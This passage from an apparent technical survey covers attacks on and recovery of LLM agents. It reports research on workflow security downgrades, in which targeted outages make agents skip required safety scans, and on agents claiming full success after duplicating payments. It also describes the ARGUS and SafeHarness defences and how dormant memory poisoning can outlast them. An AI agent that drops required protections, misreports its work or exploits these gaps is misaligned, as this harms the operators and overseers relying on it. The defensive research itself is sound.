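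How the harness computes the key determines whether a rewrite matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time interval)

where the payload is the content of the request. A hash normally changes completely if one character of its input changes. "Invoice 4471" and "Payment of invoice 4471" would therefore produce different keys and two payments. A retry in the next time interval would do the same even if the text were identical.

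*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead computes the key from selected fields of the request and by default recognizes a repeat for 24 hours. Rewording the other fields does not change the key. However, if designers select only the supplier and the amount, a second genuine invoice for the same sum on the same day is mistaken for a repeat and not paid. Selecting the invoice number avoids this, and the key stays the same after rewording or a rollback, although a repeat on the third day would still go through unless the designers extend the 24-hour limit.

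A key based on the invoice number would also have stopped the double payment that Wu and colleagues caused by making a receipt check fail. It wouldn't have stopped the fraud in the supplier example, because the only payment went to the wrong account.

### Reversible, offsettable and irreversible effects

How carefully a harness should check an action depends on what can be done about it afterwards:

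| Effect | Examples | Possible repair | Preparation before the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Renaming an account, changing a setting | Restore the earlier value | Save that value where the agent can't change it |
| Offsettable | Paying a supplier, booking a room | Refund or cancellation, often with a fee | Confirm recipient and amount, attach a key, record the deadline for cancelling |
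| Irreversible | Disclosing a customer list, deleting the only copy of a file | None, although people can limit the consequences | Check every condition immediately before the action, and require approval or a delay |

These categories depend on the other party as well as the action. Suppose the agent accidentally pays 8,400 euros to the wrong supplier, and suppliers return such payments 95 percent of the time. The average loss is 420 euros. If the recipient is a thief, the loss is likely to be the full 8,400. A designer who classifies payments as offsettable based on experience with accidents will therefore check them too little. Similarly, renaming an account is reversible, but anyone who trusted a message from that account in the meantime may have acted on it.

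Designers can sometimes move an action into a safer category. If the harness holds every first payment to a new account for three days, the company can cancel a payment during that time at no cost. The delay also gives a real supplier a chance to notice the change of account.

Models don't reliably adjust to these differences themselves. After an ambiguous failure, the agents in Li's tests repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6 percent of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3 percent. The gap may be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that agents took more care with irreversible actions. The harness should therefore apply the categories.

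### Attacks that make the agent drop its own protection

An attacker can also cause harm by making a safeguard fail and letting the agent recover. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for confidential data before uploading it, and the scanner becomes unavailable. The agent might find another scanner, or it might upload the report with a different tool and skip the scan. *The Detour Is the Danger* calls the second outcome a workflow security downgrade. The agent still does what the user asked, but without a protection that the task required.

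In this threat model, the attacker can make protective services fail for a limited time but can't change the user's instructions, the tools' descriptions, the security rules or the evidence that a check has succeeded. The attacker can cause these failures without any hostile text reaching the model. For instance, another program could use up a quota it shares with the scanner, or a low-privilege agent on the same computer could overload the disk.

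The experiments tested seven models on 12 tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying databases. Each model attempted each task without faults, with random faults and with faults aimed at the protective service, for 756 runs in total. Targeted faults led to 41 downgrades in the 249 runs that ended normally, compared with 9 in 247 for random faults. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed the task, so a test that checked only completion would have recorded a success.

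This comparison somewhat overstates the value of targeting faults, because random faults hit a protective service less often. Agents also often acted without a required protection when nothing had failed, in 84 of 251 normal runs (33.5 percent). GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 targeted runs it had worked without one from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 of its targeted runs. Several of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

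Telling the agent that a check has failed doesn't reliably help. In 68 of a further 1,296 runs with four of the models, agents planned unprotected actions even after a signature check had confirmed that the protection was missing. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dropped protections in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once, 16 when it failed twice and 20 when it failed three times. An attacker may therefore gain from repeating the outage.

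### ARGUS

*The Detour Is the Danger* proposes a defence called ARGUS, which attaches security requirements to effects instead of to particular steps. For example, an agent may replace the scanner or reorder its work, but every upload still requires a successful scan of the current file.

The Security Obligation Manager decides what each action requires and what is still missing. If P is the set of trusted rules, a the proposed action, s the current state and E the evidence so far, the missing requirements are

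U = {o ∈ O(P, a, s) | not Valid(o, E, s)}

where O(P, a, s) contains everything the rules require for that action. Evidence applies only to the file version, destination and user that the check covered. If the agent edits a report after scanning it, the scan no longer counts. If the scanner fails, the requirement remains, but a valid permission to upload remains too, so the agent needn't obtain it again.

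The Recovery Plan Validator tests an alternative plan on copies of the files and other data. Suppose the backup service fails before the agent edits a file. An alternative plan that copies the file preserves the original only if it makes the copy before the edit. Both orders use the same tools and produce a backup file, but the validator detects the difference because it examines the state before each action. It gives an acceptable plan an identifier that the agent can use once.

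The Effect Enforcement Controller checks the requirements again just before each real action, because the file or the permission may have changed since the validator examined the plan. It also checks actions outside any approved plan. If one step fails, it stops the rest and reports which steps have already happened.

A separate test of 864 runs compared three arrangements on four models: no enforcement, enforcement that only blocked unsafe actions, and enforcement that also showed the agent how to meet the missing requirement. Agents acted without a required protection 97 times in the runs without enforcement and never in the 576 runs with it. A working gate blocks such actions by design, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation worked on these tasks, rather than estimating a rate for other systems.

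When protective services failed, agents completed more tasks with guidance than with blocking alone. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, while DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 and 35 of 35, respectively. The agents executed only 21 validated plans in the whole test, so most of this gain must have come from the guidance and the gate, not from the validator.

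The threat model leaves out much of what an attacker could do to the supplier-payment agent, including planting instructions, poisoning memory, altering tool descriptions and forging evidence. ARGUS also can't control a tool that bypasses its gate, and it doesn't guarantee that actions at several services either all happen or all fail. It prevents new unprotected effects but doesn't repair earlier ones.

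### An order for recovery

For intrusions, Deswarte (2001), in *MAFTIA*, includes damage assessment in error handling and has fault handling diagnose both the attack and the vulnerability. An agent needs further steps for external effects and permissions, which suggests the following order:

1. Suspend the agent's authority. Revoke its credentials at the services that accept them, including any it passed to other agents, and cancel its scheduled jobs. Stopping the agent's process isn't enough, because all of these can continue without it. This comes first because every later step takes time.
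2. Preserve the evidence. Copy the memory, context and logs to a place where the agent can't write. A restore would otherwise overwrite the material that shows how the attack entered.
3. Find the extent of the damage. Trace the attack back to its entry and forward to every record and effect that it influenced. Compare the agent's account with the services' own records, because agents reported full success in 90 percent of the episodes in which Li found a duplicate. Repeat the comparison later, since a request sent before the suspension may still take effect.
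4. Restore the agent's state. The previous step has to come first because it shows which checkpoint is clean. The restored agent won't remember effects that happened after the checkpoint, so add them from the services' records.
5. Repair the external effects. Take each argument from a trusted record, give each offsetting action its own key, and start with the latest effects when earlier ones depend on them.
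6. Remove the cause. This includes both the planted text and the vulnerability that let it work. It can follow the repair because a suspended agent can't be exploited again, while stolen money becomes harder to recover. But it must come before any authority returns.
7. Revalidate permissions. An earlier approval may rest on a false summary, may already have served its purpose, or may have expired during the recovery.
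8. Return privileges gradually, because the search for damage may have missed something.

Some repairs are too urgent to wait their turn in this order. For example, a person can ask the bank to freeze a payment as soon as the agent's authority is suspended, because the request depends on the bank's records and not on the agent's state. But suspension always comes first, copying the evidence always comes before the restore, and the cause is always removed before the agent regains any authority.

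The seventh step has some experimental support. ARGUS tested scripted cases in which an authorization expired, changed or became unavailable between the approval of a recovery plan and its last action. A version that trusted the original authorization rejected none of 112 such actions, while a version that checked the current one rejected all 112. The second version also required a new approval when a payment fee changed from 20 to 21, although both were below the limit. The cases ran only on a local payment ledger, without a language model.

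### Automatic rollback and graded privileges

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, automate parts of this procedure. Their system, SafeHarness, saves the files, the memory and the position in the run's history at regular intervals. A second model examines suspicious tool calls and judges whether the user's request or an injection caused them. If it blames an injection, the harness blocks the call, restores the latest checkpoint and lowers the agent's privileges by one level:

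| Level | Tools the agent can no longer use |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Destructive tools |
| 2 | Also network tools |
| 3 | Also tools that execute programs |
| 4 | Everything except reading |

After a run of safe actions, for example five, the agent regains one level.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with five kinds of attack, three agent designs and two modes of one DeepSeek model. In a simple agent using the model's ordinary mode, SafeHarness reduced the attack success rate from 49.2 to 26.4 percent, while the share of tasks that received a meaningful response fell only from 95.3 to 94.3 percent. In a design where a second agent criticized each action, that share fell from 86.5 to 77.9 percent. These results are for the whole system, including its input filters and permission checks, so they don't show how much rollback contributed. The tools were simulated, and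 none of the attackers adapted to the defence.

The graded privileges are useful because a suspicion doesn't have to shut down the whole agent. The rules for rollback and for regaining privileges are less suitable after memory poisoning. The latest checkpoint may already contain the poison, which is why finding the extent of the damage should come before the restore. Safe actions also prove little about a dormant fault. Suppose a poisoned record becomes active in 1 of every 50 steps, independently. An agent on level 4 needs 20 safe steps to regain all its privileges, and the chance that the record stays dormant throughout is

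0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So in two cases out of three, the agent would regain full privileges with the poison still in place. An attacker who controls the trigger could make this certain. The agent should therefore regain its privileges only after the cause is gone and its results match an independent record, no matter how many steps have passed without incident.

### Recovery of the supplier-payment agent

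Suppose the real supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid its invoice for 8,400 euros. The company revokes the agent's payment credentials, stops two payments scheduled for that evening and asks the bank to freeze the original transfer. It then copies the agent's memory, mail and logs to separate storage.

Next, the company compares every account the agent has paid since the last known clean checkpoint with the supplier contracts. It finds the false email, the false record and one more affected payment, which was one of the two scheduled for that evening. That payment, for 2,300 euros, never left the company, so it needs no offsetting action. If the thief has already withdrawn the 8,400 euros, the bank may recover nothing, and the company has to accept the loss or claim it from an insurer.

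After restoring the agent's memory, the company still owes the real supplier 8,400 euros. If the key is the invoice number, the bank will treat a second payment under that key as a repeat and either return the old result or refuse it. This is the intended behavior, but it means a person has to authorize the correct payment as a new action with a new key. An agent that could create such keys on its own could also bypass the protection against double payments.

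To remove the cause, the company quarantines the email, takes away the agent's right to change bank details, and adds the independent register that the original system lacked. Deleting the email alone would leave the agent open to the next one. The manager then reviews all pending approvals again, with the account from the register shown beside each invoice, because the old approvals covered whatever account the agent had in memory.

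At first the agent only prepares payments for a clerk to send. If all its drafts match the register for a week, it may pay up to 500 euros by itself, and later it returns to its normal limit of 20,000 euros a day. SafeHarness's levels wouldn't fit this agent well, because they classify tools by type and a payment of 50 euros uses the same tool as one of 5,000. Limits on amounts and recipients restrict the possible loss more directly.

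### Denial of service and safe stopping

An attacker who can trigger recovery at will can keep the agent from working. If the agent runs for U hours between recoveries and each recovery takes R hours, its availability is

U / (U + R)

With a recovery time of 4 hours and one alarm a week, availability is about 98 percent. If an attacker sends a suspicious email one hour after every restart, availability falls to 20 percent. In SafeHarness, an attacker who provokes repeated alarms could restrict the agent to reading only and keep it from completing the five safe actions it needs to regain a level.

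The company can reduce this danger by matching the response to the evidence. If the payment function refuses an unconfirmed account, the safeguard has worked, and holding that supplier's payments may be enough. An agent with 40 suppliers can keep paying the other 39. A completed payment to the wrong account is much stronger evidence and justifies the full procedure, because an attacker can't cause one without getting past the payment function, no matter how many emails they send. Limiting the number of recoveries per day would work poorly, because the attacker could use up the allowance before the real attack.

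Some attacks will still force the agent to stop. A specification can permit this, as in the scheme by Wang and colleagues, but it has to say when stopping is correct. For ARGUS, stopping is correct if the agent's authority has been revoked or no safe route remains. Combined with the need to report external effects, this suggests that an agent stops correctly when all of these conditions hold:

- The next action requires a protection or permission that is missing or that the harness can't verify.
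- No authorized alternative can supply it within the deadline and the budget.
- The agent starts nothing further and gives a responsible person a list of completed effects and effects with an unknown outcome.

The second condition prevents an agent from counting every refusal as a success. GPT-4o mini completed many more tasks once ARGUS told it how to meet the missing requirements, so a large share of its earlier stops had been unnecessary. The third condition prevents an agent from abandoning a payment whose outcome is unknown.

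Whether a model stops also depends on the information it gets from the harness. When Li's agents had no way to check an outcome, they asked a human operator in 87 percent of cases and duplicated only 13 percent of actions. When they could check, they usually did and trusted the result, and they duplicated about 30 percent. In another test, the harness included a notice that it would verify any retry. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3 percent of late-request cases, down from 12 percent, and duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent. Designers should therefore not promise the model a check that can't establish the outcome.

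Rollback may also interfere with stopping, since it can remove the failed attempt from the agent's context. Woo and colleagues found severe stopping failures in Llama models when they deleted the failed exchange. They avoided these failures by keeping the exchange and adding a message about the error. A restored agent should therefore receive a short record of what failed and why.

Even when the agent is right to stop, suppliers may charge for late payment, and some may stop delivering. An attacker who wants to delay payments can therefore succeed by causing the agent to stop correctly. The company needs a manual way to pay urgent invoices while the agent is suspended, using the register and the signed contracts. Incoming email must not be able to interrupt this process.

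## Measuring dependability against an attacker

A company that returns a repaired payment agent to service will want to know how likely the next fraud is. If the agent had made 2 accidental wrong payments in 40,000, the company could expect about 1 such error in every 20,000 payments while the work stayed similar. The agent's fraud record is much less informative, because a year without fraud may mean either that the agent resists attacks or that nobody attacked it.

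### Effort in place of time

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues looked for a security measure that would work like a failure rate. The official ratings of the time ranked systems largely by the safeguards their developers had built in, so a higher rank did not guarantee fewer breaches in use.

Reliability theory counts failures over time because time roughly represents the load on a system. Time doesn't represent the load from attackers, since a system nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time to failure with effort to breach, where effort can include the attacker's money, hours, skill and practice on a different system.

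Let F(e) be the probability that an attack succeeds by the time the attacker has spent effort e, and let G be the distribution of the effort that attackers spend. The probability that an attack succeeds is

P(breach) = ∫ F(e) dG(e)

Littlewood and colleagues study only F, because they see resistance to a given effort as a property of the system, while G depends on the system's surroundings. Suppose a thief who spends a day attacking the payment agent succeeds with probability 0.02, and one who spends a month succeeds with probability 0.4. If 90 percent of thieves spend a day and the rest spend a month, 5.8 percent of attacks succeed. If the company starts paying larger invoices and half the thieves spend a month, the success rate rises to 21 percent, although the agent hasn't changed.

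Owners can use this approach to settle questions they already have to settle, such as whether a safeguard makes fraud cost more than it earns. The data can also be collected for some attacks. The adaptive attack on an email assistant described earlier in effect measured effort, since it recorded how many rounds of rewriting an attacker needed.

Effort can also describe attacks for which a system's time in use is irrelevant. Almost all the effort behind a Trojan horse, for example, comes before the system is in use, and triggering it later takes almost no effort. Littlewood and colleagues still consider such attacks perhaps the hardest to model, because how attackers trigger them during use seems difficult to describe. They call their work tentative and recommend starting with systems that have modest security requirements, because only those are breached often enough to study.

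Later experiments included a pilot study of whether researchers could collect such data, which Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues describe in *On measurement of operational security*. In *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995), Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues investigated how to measure attackers' effort and reward. The wider field made little progress on validating its methods, and *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of work from 1981 to 2008, found the validity of most of them "strikingly unclear".

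### Transitions between system states

A stochastic model can also describe what happens inside the system during an attack. Goseva-Popstojanova, Wang and colleagues model this with nine states in *Characterizing Intrusion Tolerant Systems Using a State Transition Model*. The system starts in a good state, becomes vulnerable and then comes under active attack. Redundancy may then mask the damage, or the compromise may go undetected. If the system detects the attack, it enters a triage state, from which it can recover fully, continue with essential services only, shut down securely or fail with an alarm.

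The model classifies attacks by their impact, so it also covers unknown attacks with impacts similar to those of known ones. This is useful for recovery, because a system has to deal with damage long before anyone knows whether an attacker or an accident caused it.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues give no probabilities for the transitions and leave quantification to later work. As an invented example, suppose the system masks 30 percent of active attacks, detects 50 percent and misses 20 percent, and that 4 percent of the detected attacks still end in failure. The probability of a bad outcome is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.22. If attackers learn what triggers detection and avoid it, the detected attacks become missed ones and the probability rises to 0.7. The model describes behaviour under a specific attack and configuration, so each new kind of attack may need new numbers.

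### Guarantees within a stated fault model

A designer can avoid these estimates by proving that service stays correct under every attack the fault model allows, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The guarantee holds however long an attacker spends, provided the extra effort doesn't break an assumption. On this view, an average over attacks is meaningless because attackers look for whichever attack works best.

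Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) quotes a paper by Cormac Herley, who points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. A proof can show that a system is secure, at least against the attacks in the fault model.

Herley's argument is also a problem for designers who think only about worst cases. No observation can refute the claim that a safeguard is necessary, so new information can justify adding safeguards but never removing them. Proofs can also mislead. In *Another look at "provable security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several typical results in cryptography and found convincing informal reasons to reject some of the conclusions that the formal language suggested.

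### Whether past attacks predict future ones

Both sides can accept that a proof is valid if its assumptions hold, and that an experiment measures how often the tested attacks succeeded. They disagree about whether such measurements predict how often later attacks will succeed well enough to guide decisions.

To test this, several independent teams could attack the same unchanged agent and record their effort. Researchers would estimate the distribution of effort to breach from half the teams and use it to predict the other half's results, then repeat the experiment a year later with newer attack tools. Accurate predictions would support the stochastic position, while a new technique that cut the necessary effort from weeks to minutes would count against it.

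The existing evidence on agents suggests caution in using a defence's success rate against older attacks to predict its performance against newer ones. In Choi and colleagues' tests, defences that stopped nearly all planted instructions, the older attack, let through a large share of data injections. Worst-case guarantees also need evidence. If investigators recorded which assumption was false in each incident, designers could learn how often guarantees fail in practice and why.

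How well a defender can forecast attacks probably depends on the attacker. An email provider that sees millions of similar fraudulent messages may be able to forecast next month's rate. A single company can hardly forecast a targeted attack that it may face only once.

### A bound that combines the two

Let H be the event that all the assumptions of the fault model hold during some period, and let B be the event that the system fails in that period. Then

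P(B) ≤ P(not H) + P(H) × P(B | H)

The right-hand side is an upper limit because a system may happen to survive a false assumption. If the assumptions hold with probability 0.9 and the mechanism then fails 0.1 percent of the time, the bound is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

or about 10.1 percent. As with coverage, the assumptions dominate: raising their probability to 0.99 lowers the bound to 1.1 percent. Under attack, the true probability may be close to the bound, because someone who discovers a false assumption will try to exploit it.

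P(B | H) must be the failure probability under the worst attack that the fault model allows, so it comes from worst-case analysis rather than an average over random tests. For a fully deterministic mechanism, a proof can show that this probability is zero.

Estimating P(not H) requires stochastic methods. Designers can split H into separate assumptions and add up the chances that each is false. For the supplier-payment agent over one year, they might estimate a 1 percent chance that the payment function has an exploitable flaw, a 2 percent chance that another route to the bank exists, and a 0.5 percent chance that a thief deceives both clerks. If these are the only assumptions, P(not H) is at most 3.5 percent. This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent, as when one attacker makes several assumptions fail together.

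These estimates should specify the attacker's level of effort. For example, the company could commission fake calls to its clerks and record how much preparation a successful deception takes.

A company that deploys the agent has already judged the assumptions likely enough to rely on. Writing that judgement down as a probability lets others challenge it, though someone who wants only guarantees may object that this adds a guess to a proof. The estimates also help the company decide where to improve the system. Here, searching for other routes to the bank would help more than adding a third clerk.

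### What different tests can support

Experimenters choose test cases in three main ways:

| Test | Choice of cases | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random fault injection | At random from an assumed mix of accidents | A low failure rate for accidents, if the mix resembles real use |
| Fixed set of attacks | In advance, with the same attacks for every system | Resistance to those attacks, and comparisons between versions or defences |
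| Adaptive testing | In response to the defence and to earlier results | Resistance to an attacker with that knowledge, method and budget |

If N independent random tests produce no failures, the failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is roughly 3/N for large N. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of about 0.3 percent. Like any estimate of coverage from fault injection, this limit applies only to the mix of faults in the tests.

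Developers can run a fixed set of attacks against every version of a system to see whether a change has reopened an old weakness. The results become less informative once developers have adjusted their defences to the set or attackers have switched to other attacks.

Adaptive testing comes closest to measuring the effort needed to breach a system. Its success rate is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, since a better attacker may do more. A low rate from a weak search for attacks can look like a strong defence, so testers should report how much the attacker knew about the defence, how many attempts were allowed and how the success rate grew with each further attempt.

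Repeated attempts matter even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Wang and colleagues describe pass^k, a measure of whether an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. It works equally well for a defence. If experimenters run one attack n times from a clean start and the defence holds c times, the estimated probability that it holds k times in a row is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A defence that held in 9 of 10 runs has an estimated chance of only 50 percent of holding five times in a row. The formula assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns.

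The choice of runs also limits what a test can show. CUA-Recovery, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, places agents in 2,250 desktop states that already contain an error. Agents were aware of the error in at most 44 percent of cases. Because every run starts with an error, this result gives some evidence about detection but cannot show how often agents get into such states.

### Measures of recovery

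A single success rate hides much of what matters in recovery. Five measures together give a fuller account:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Of the attacked runs that would have succeeded without the attack, the share that still end with correct service | An agent that can do only easy tasks may score well |
| Work lost | The share of legitimate changes since the intrusion that recovery removes | An agent that repairs nothing loses no work |
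| Time to restore | The time from the intrusion until correct service returns | An average over successful recoveries ignores the failed ones |
| Recurrence | The share of recovered agents in which the same cause produces another error within a stated period | A short test may miss a dormant fault |
| Protections preserved | The share of later actions that have every protection the task requires | An agent that replaces risky actions with harmless ones may score well |

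Experimenters should split the time to restore into the time before detection and the time after it, because better monitoring shortens the first and faster repair shortens the second. They also need to count the runs that never recover. If nine agents recover in two hours and a tenth never does, it is fair to report "90 percent within two hours", but "an average of two hours" leaves out the agent that never recovered.

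Testing whether a failure recurs after recovery takes many tasks. If a remaining poisoned record has an independent 1 in 50 chance of becoming active in each task, experimenters need to run 149 tasks after recovery to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this happen at least once. The attacker should also remain active during these tasks, since a real attacker may repeat the attack as soon as the agent returns to service.

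Recovery can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. Experimenters should therefore also trigger recovery in healthy runs and count how many fail as a result.

### UndoBench

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate an agent's ability to recover from its ability to do the task at all. Their benchmark contains 36 workflows in eight business areas, including payments, databases and messaging. Each workflow runs twice from the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. If Cᵢ is 1 when the normal run of pair i succeeds and Fᵢ is 1 when the faulted run succeeds, the conditional recovery success rate is

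CRSR = Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

A faulted run succeeds only if it reaches the goal without duplicate or missing effects. The benchmark checks this against a log of what the services did, so an agent can't pass by claiming success.

The main experiment used 12 workflows, two small Llama models and 2,880 pairs of runs. In each faulted run, a service carried out the agent's request but its reply was lost. The agents succeeded in 83.54 percent of normal runs, and the CRSR was 46.72 percent. When the harness simply retried after an error, it duplicated an effect in 53.33 percent of runs.

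More recent models did no better. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 had a combined CRSR of 21 percent, compared with 43 percent for the small models.

Idempotence keys raised the CRSR of the two recent models from 21 to only 33 percent, because three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognized the keys. When Sah and colleagues added this support to every service, the rate rose to 97 percent and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures occurred before the agent called any tool, when the model returned an empty or invalid response. The low recovery rate was therefore due mainly to the services and the harness.

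The moment of the fault also mattered. On four workflows that allowed the comparison, the recent models had these conditional recovery rates:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Retry with a local log | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

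During a change, checking before a retry helped in only one workflow, where the agent could see that a new service was already running and continue from there. In another, an interrupted operation had left a lock file that checking alone couldn't remove. Sah and colleagues added the checking method after the main experiment, so its results are exploratory.

UndoBench includes no attacker, but the table gives a rough idea of how much one could lower recovery rates. If accidental faults were equally common at all three moments, simple retries would recover in about 40 percent of cases and checking first in about 59 percent. An attacker who could choose the moment would interrupt the change itself, and the rates would fall to 0 percent for simple retries and 26 percent for checking first.

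The number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. With faults before the change, the recent models produced no duplicates in 3,028 runs that counted towards the CRSR. If these runs were independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the duplicate rate would be about 0.1 percent. But the runs came from at most 11 workflows, each repeated many times. If each workflow counts as one observation, the data can't rule out duplicates in up to 24 percent of similar workflows. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that repeated seeds add no independent tasks.

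Each run also contains only one fault, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a recovered agent would withstand a second. Sah and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't guarantee resilience against cascading or adversarial failures.

### How much research covers recovery

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on malicious attacks against agents and identified 452 safeguards. It classified only 2 of them (0.4 percent) as recovery, which it defines to cover logging, revoking access, notifying those affected and responding to incidents. Rollback and memory cleanup fall under a separate "corrective" category, which has 14 safeguards. Together the two categories make up 3.5 percent of the safeguards, compared with 54.6 percent for prevention and 31.2 percent for detection.

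The exact counts are uncertain. Before settling their differences, the review's two coders had identified 412 and 218 safeguards, with 172 in common. When both classified the same safeguard, they chose the same category 69 percent of the time. The published search strings also contain many terms for attacks but none for rollback or repair, so the review may have missed recovery work that isn't presented as security research. Even so, a few misclassified or missing safeguards wouldn't change the large difference between prevention and recovery.

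The same review considered only pairs of an attack and a safeguard that a source explicitly connected. Of these 660 pairs, 382 (57.9 percent) were untested, so most of the protection that researchers claimed had not been tested directly. Truong-Le and colleagues rated the protection in the 278 tested pairs as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139.

Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different literature. In their survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, they call rollback "the rarest capability". They describe the collection as a map of a limited area rather than a complete census. It also includes benchmarks for long contexts and document retrieval, many of which had no reason to study recovery, so the share of works on rollback would understate how much researchers who build agent memory study it. They also propose a test protocol that scores how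 an agent changes and recovers its stored state instead of how well it answers questions, but so far they have only piloted it.
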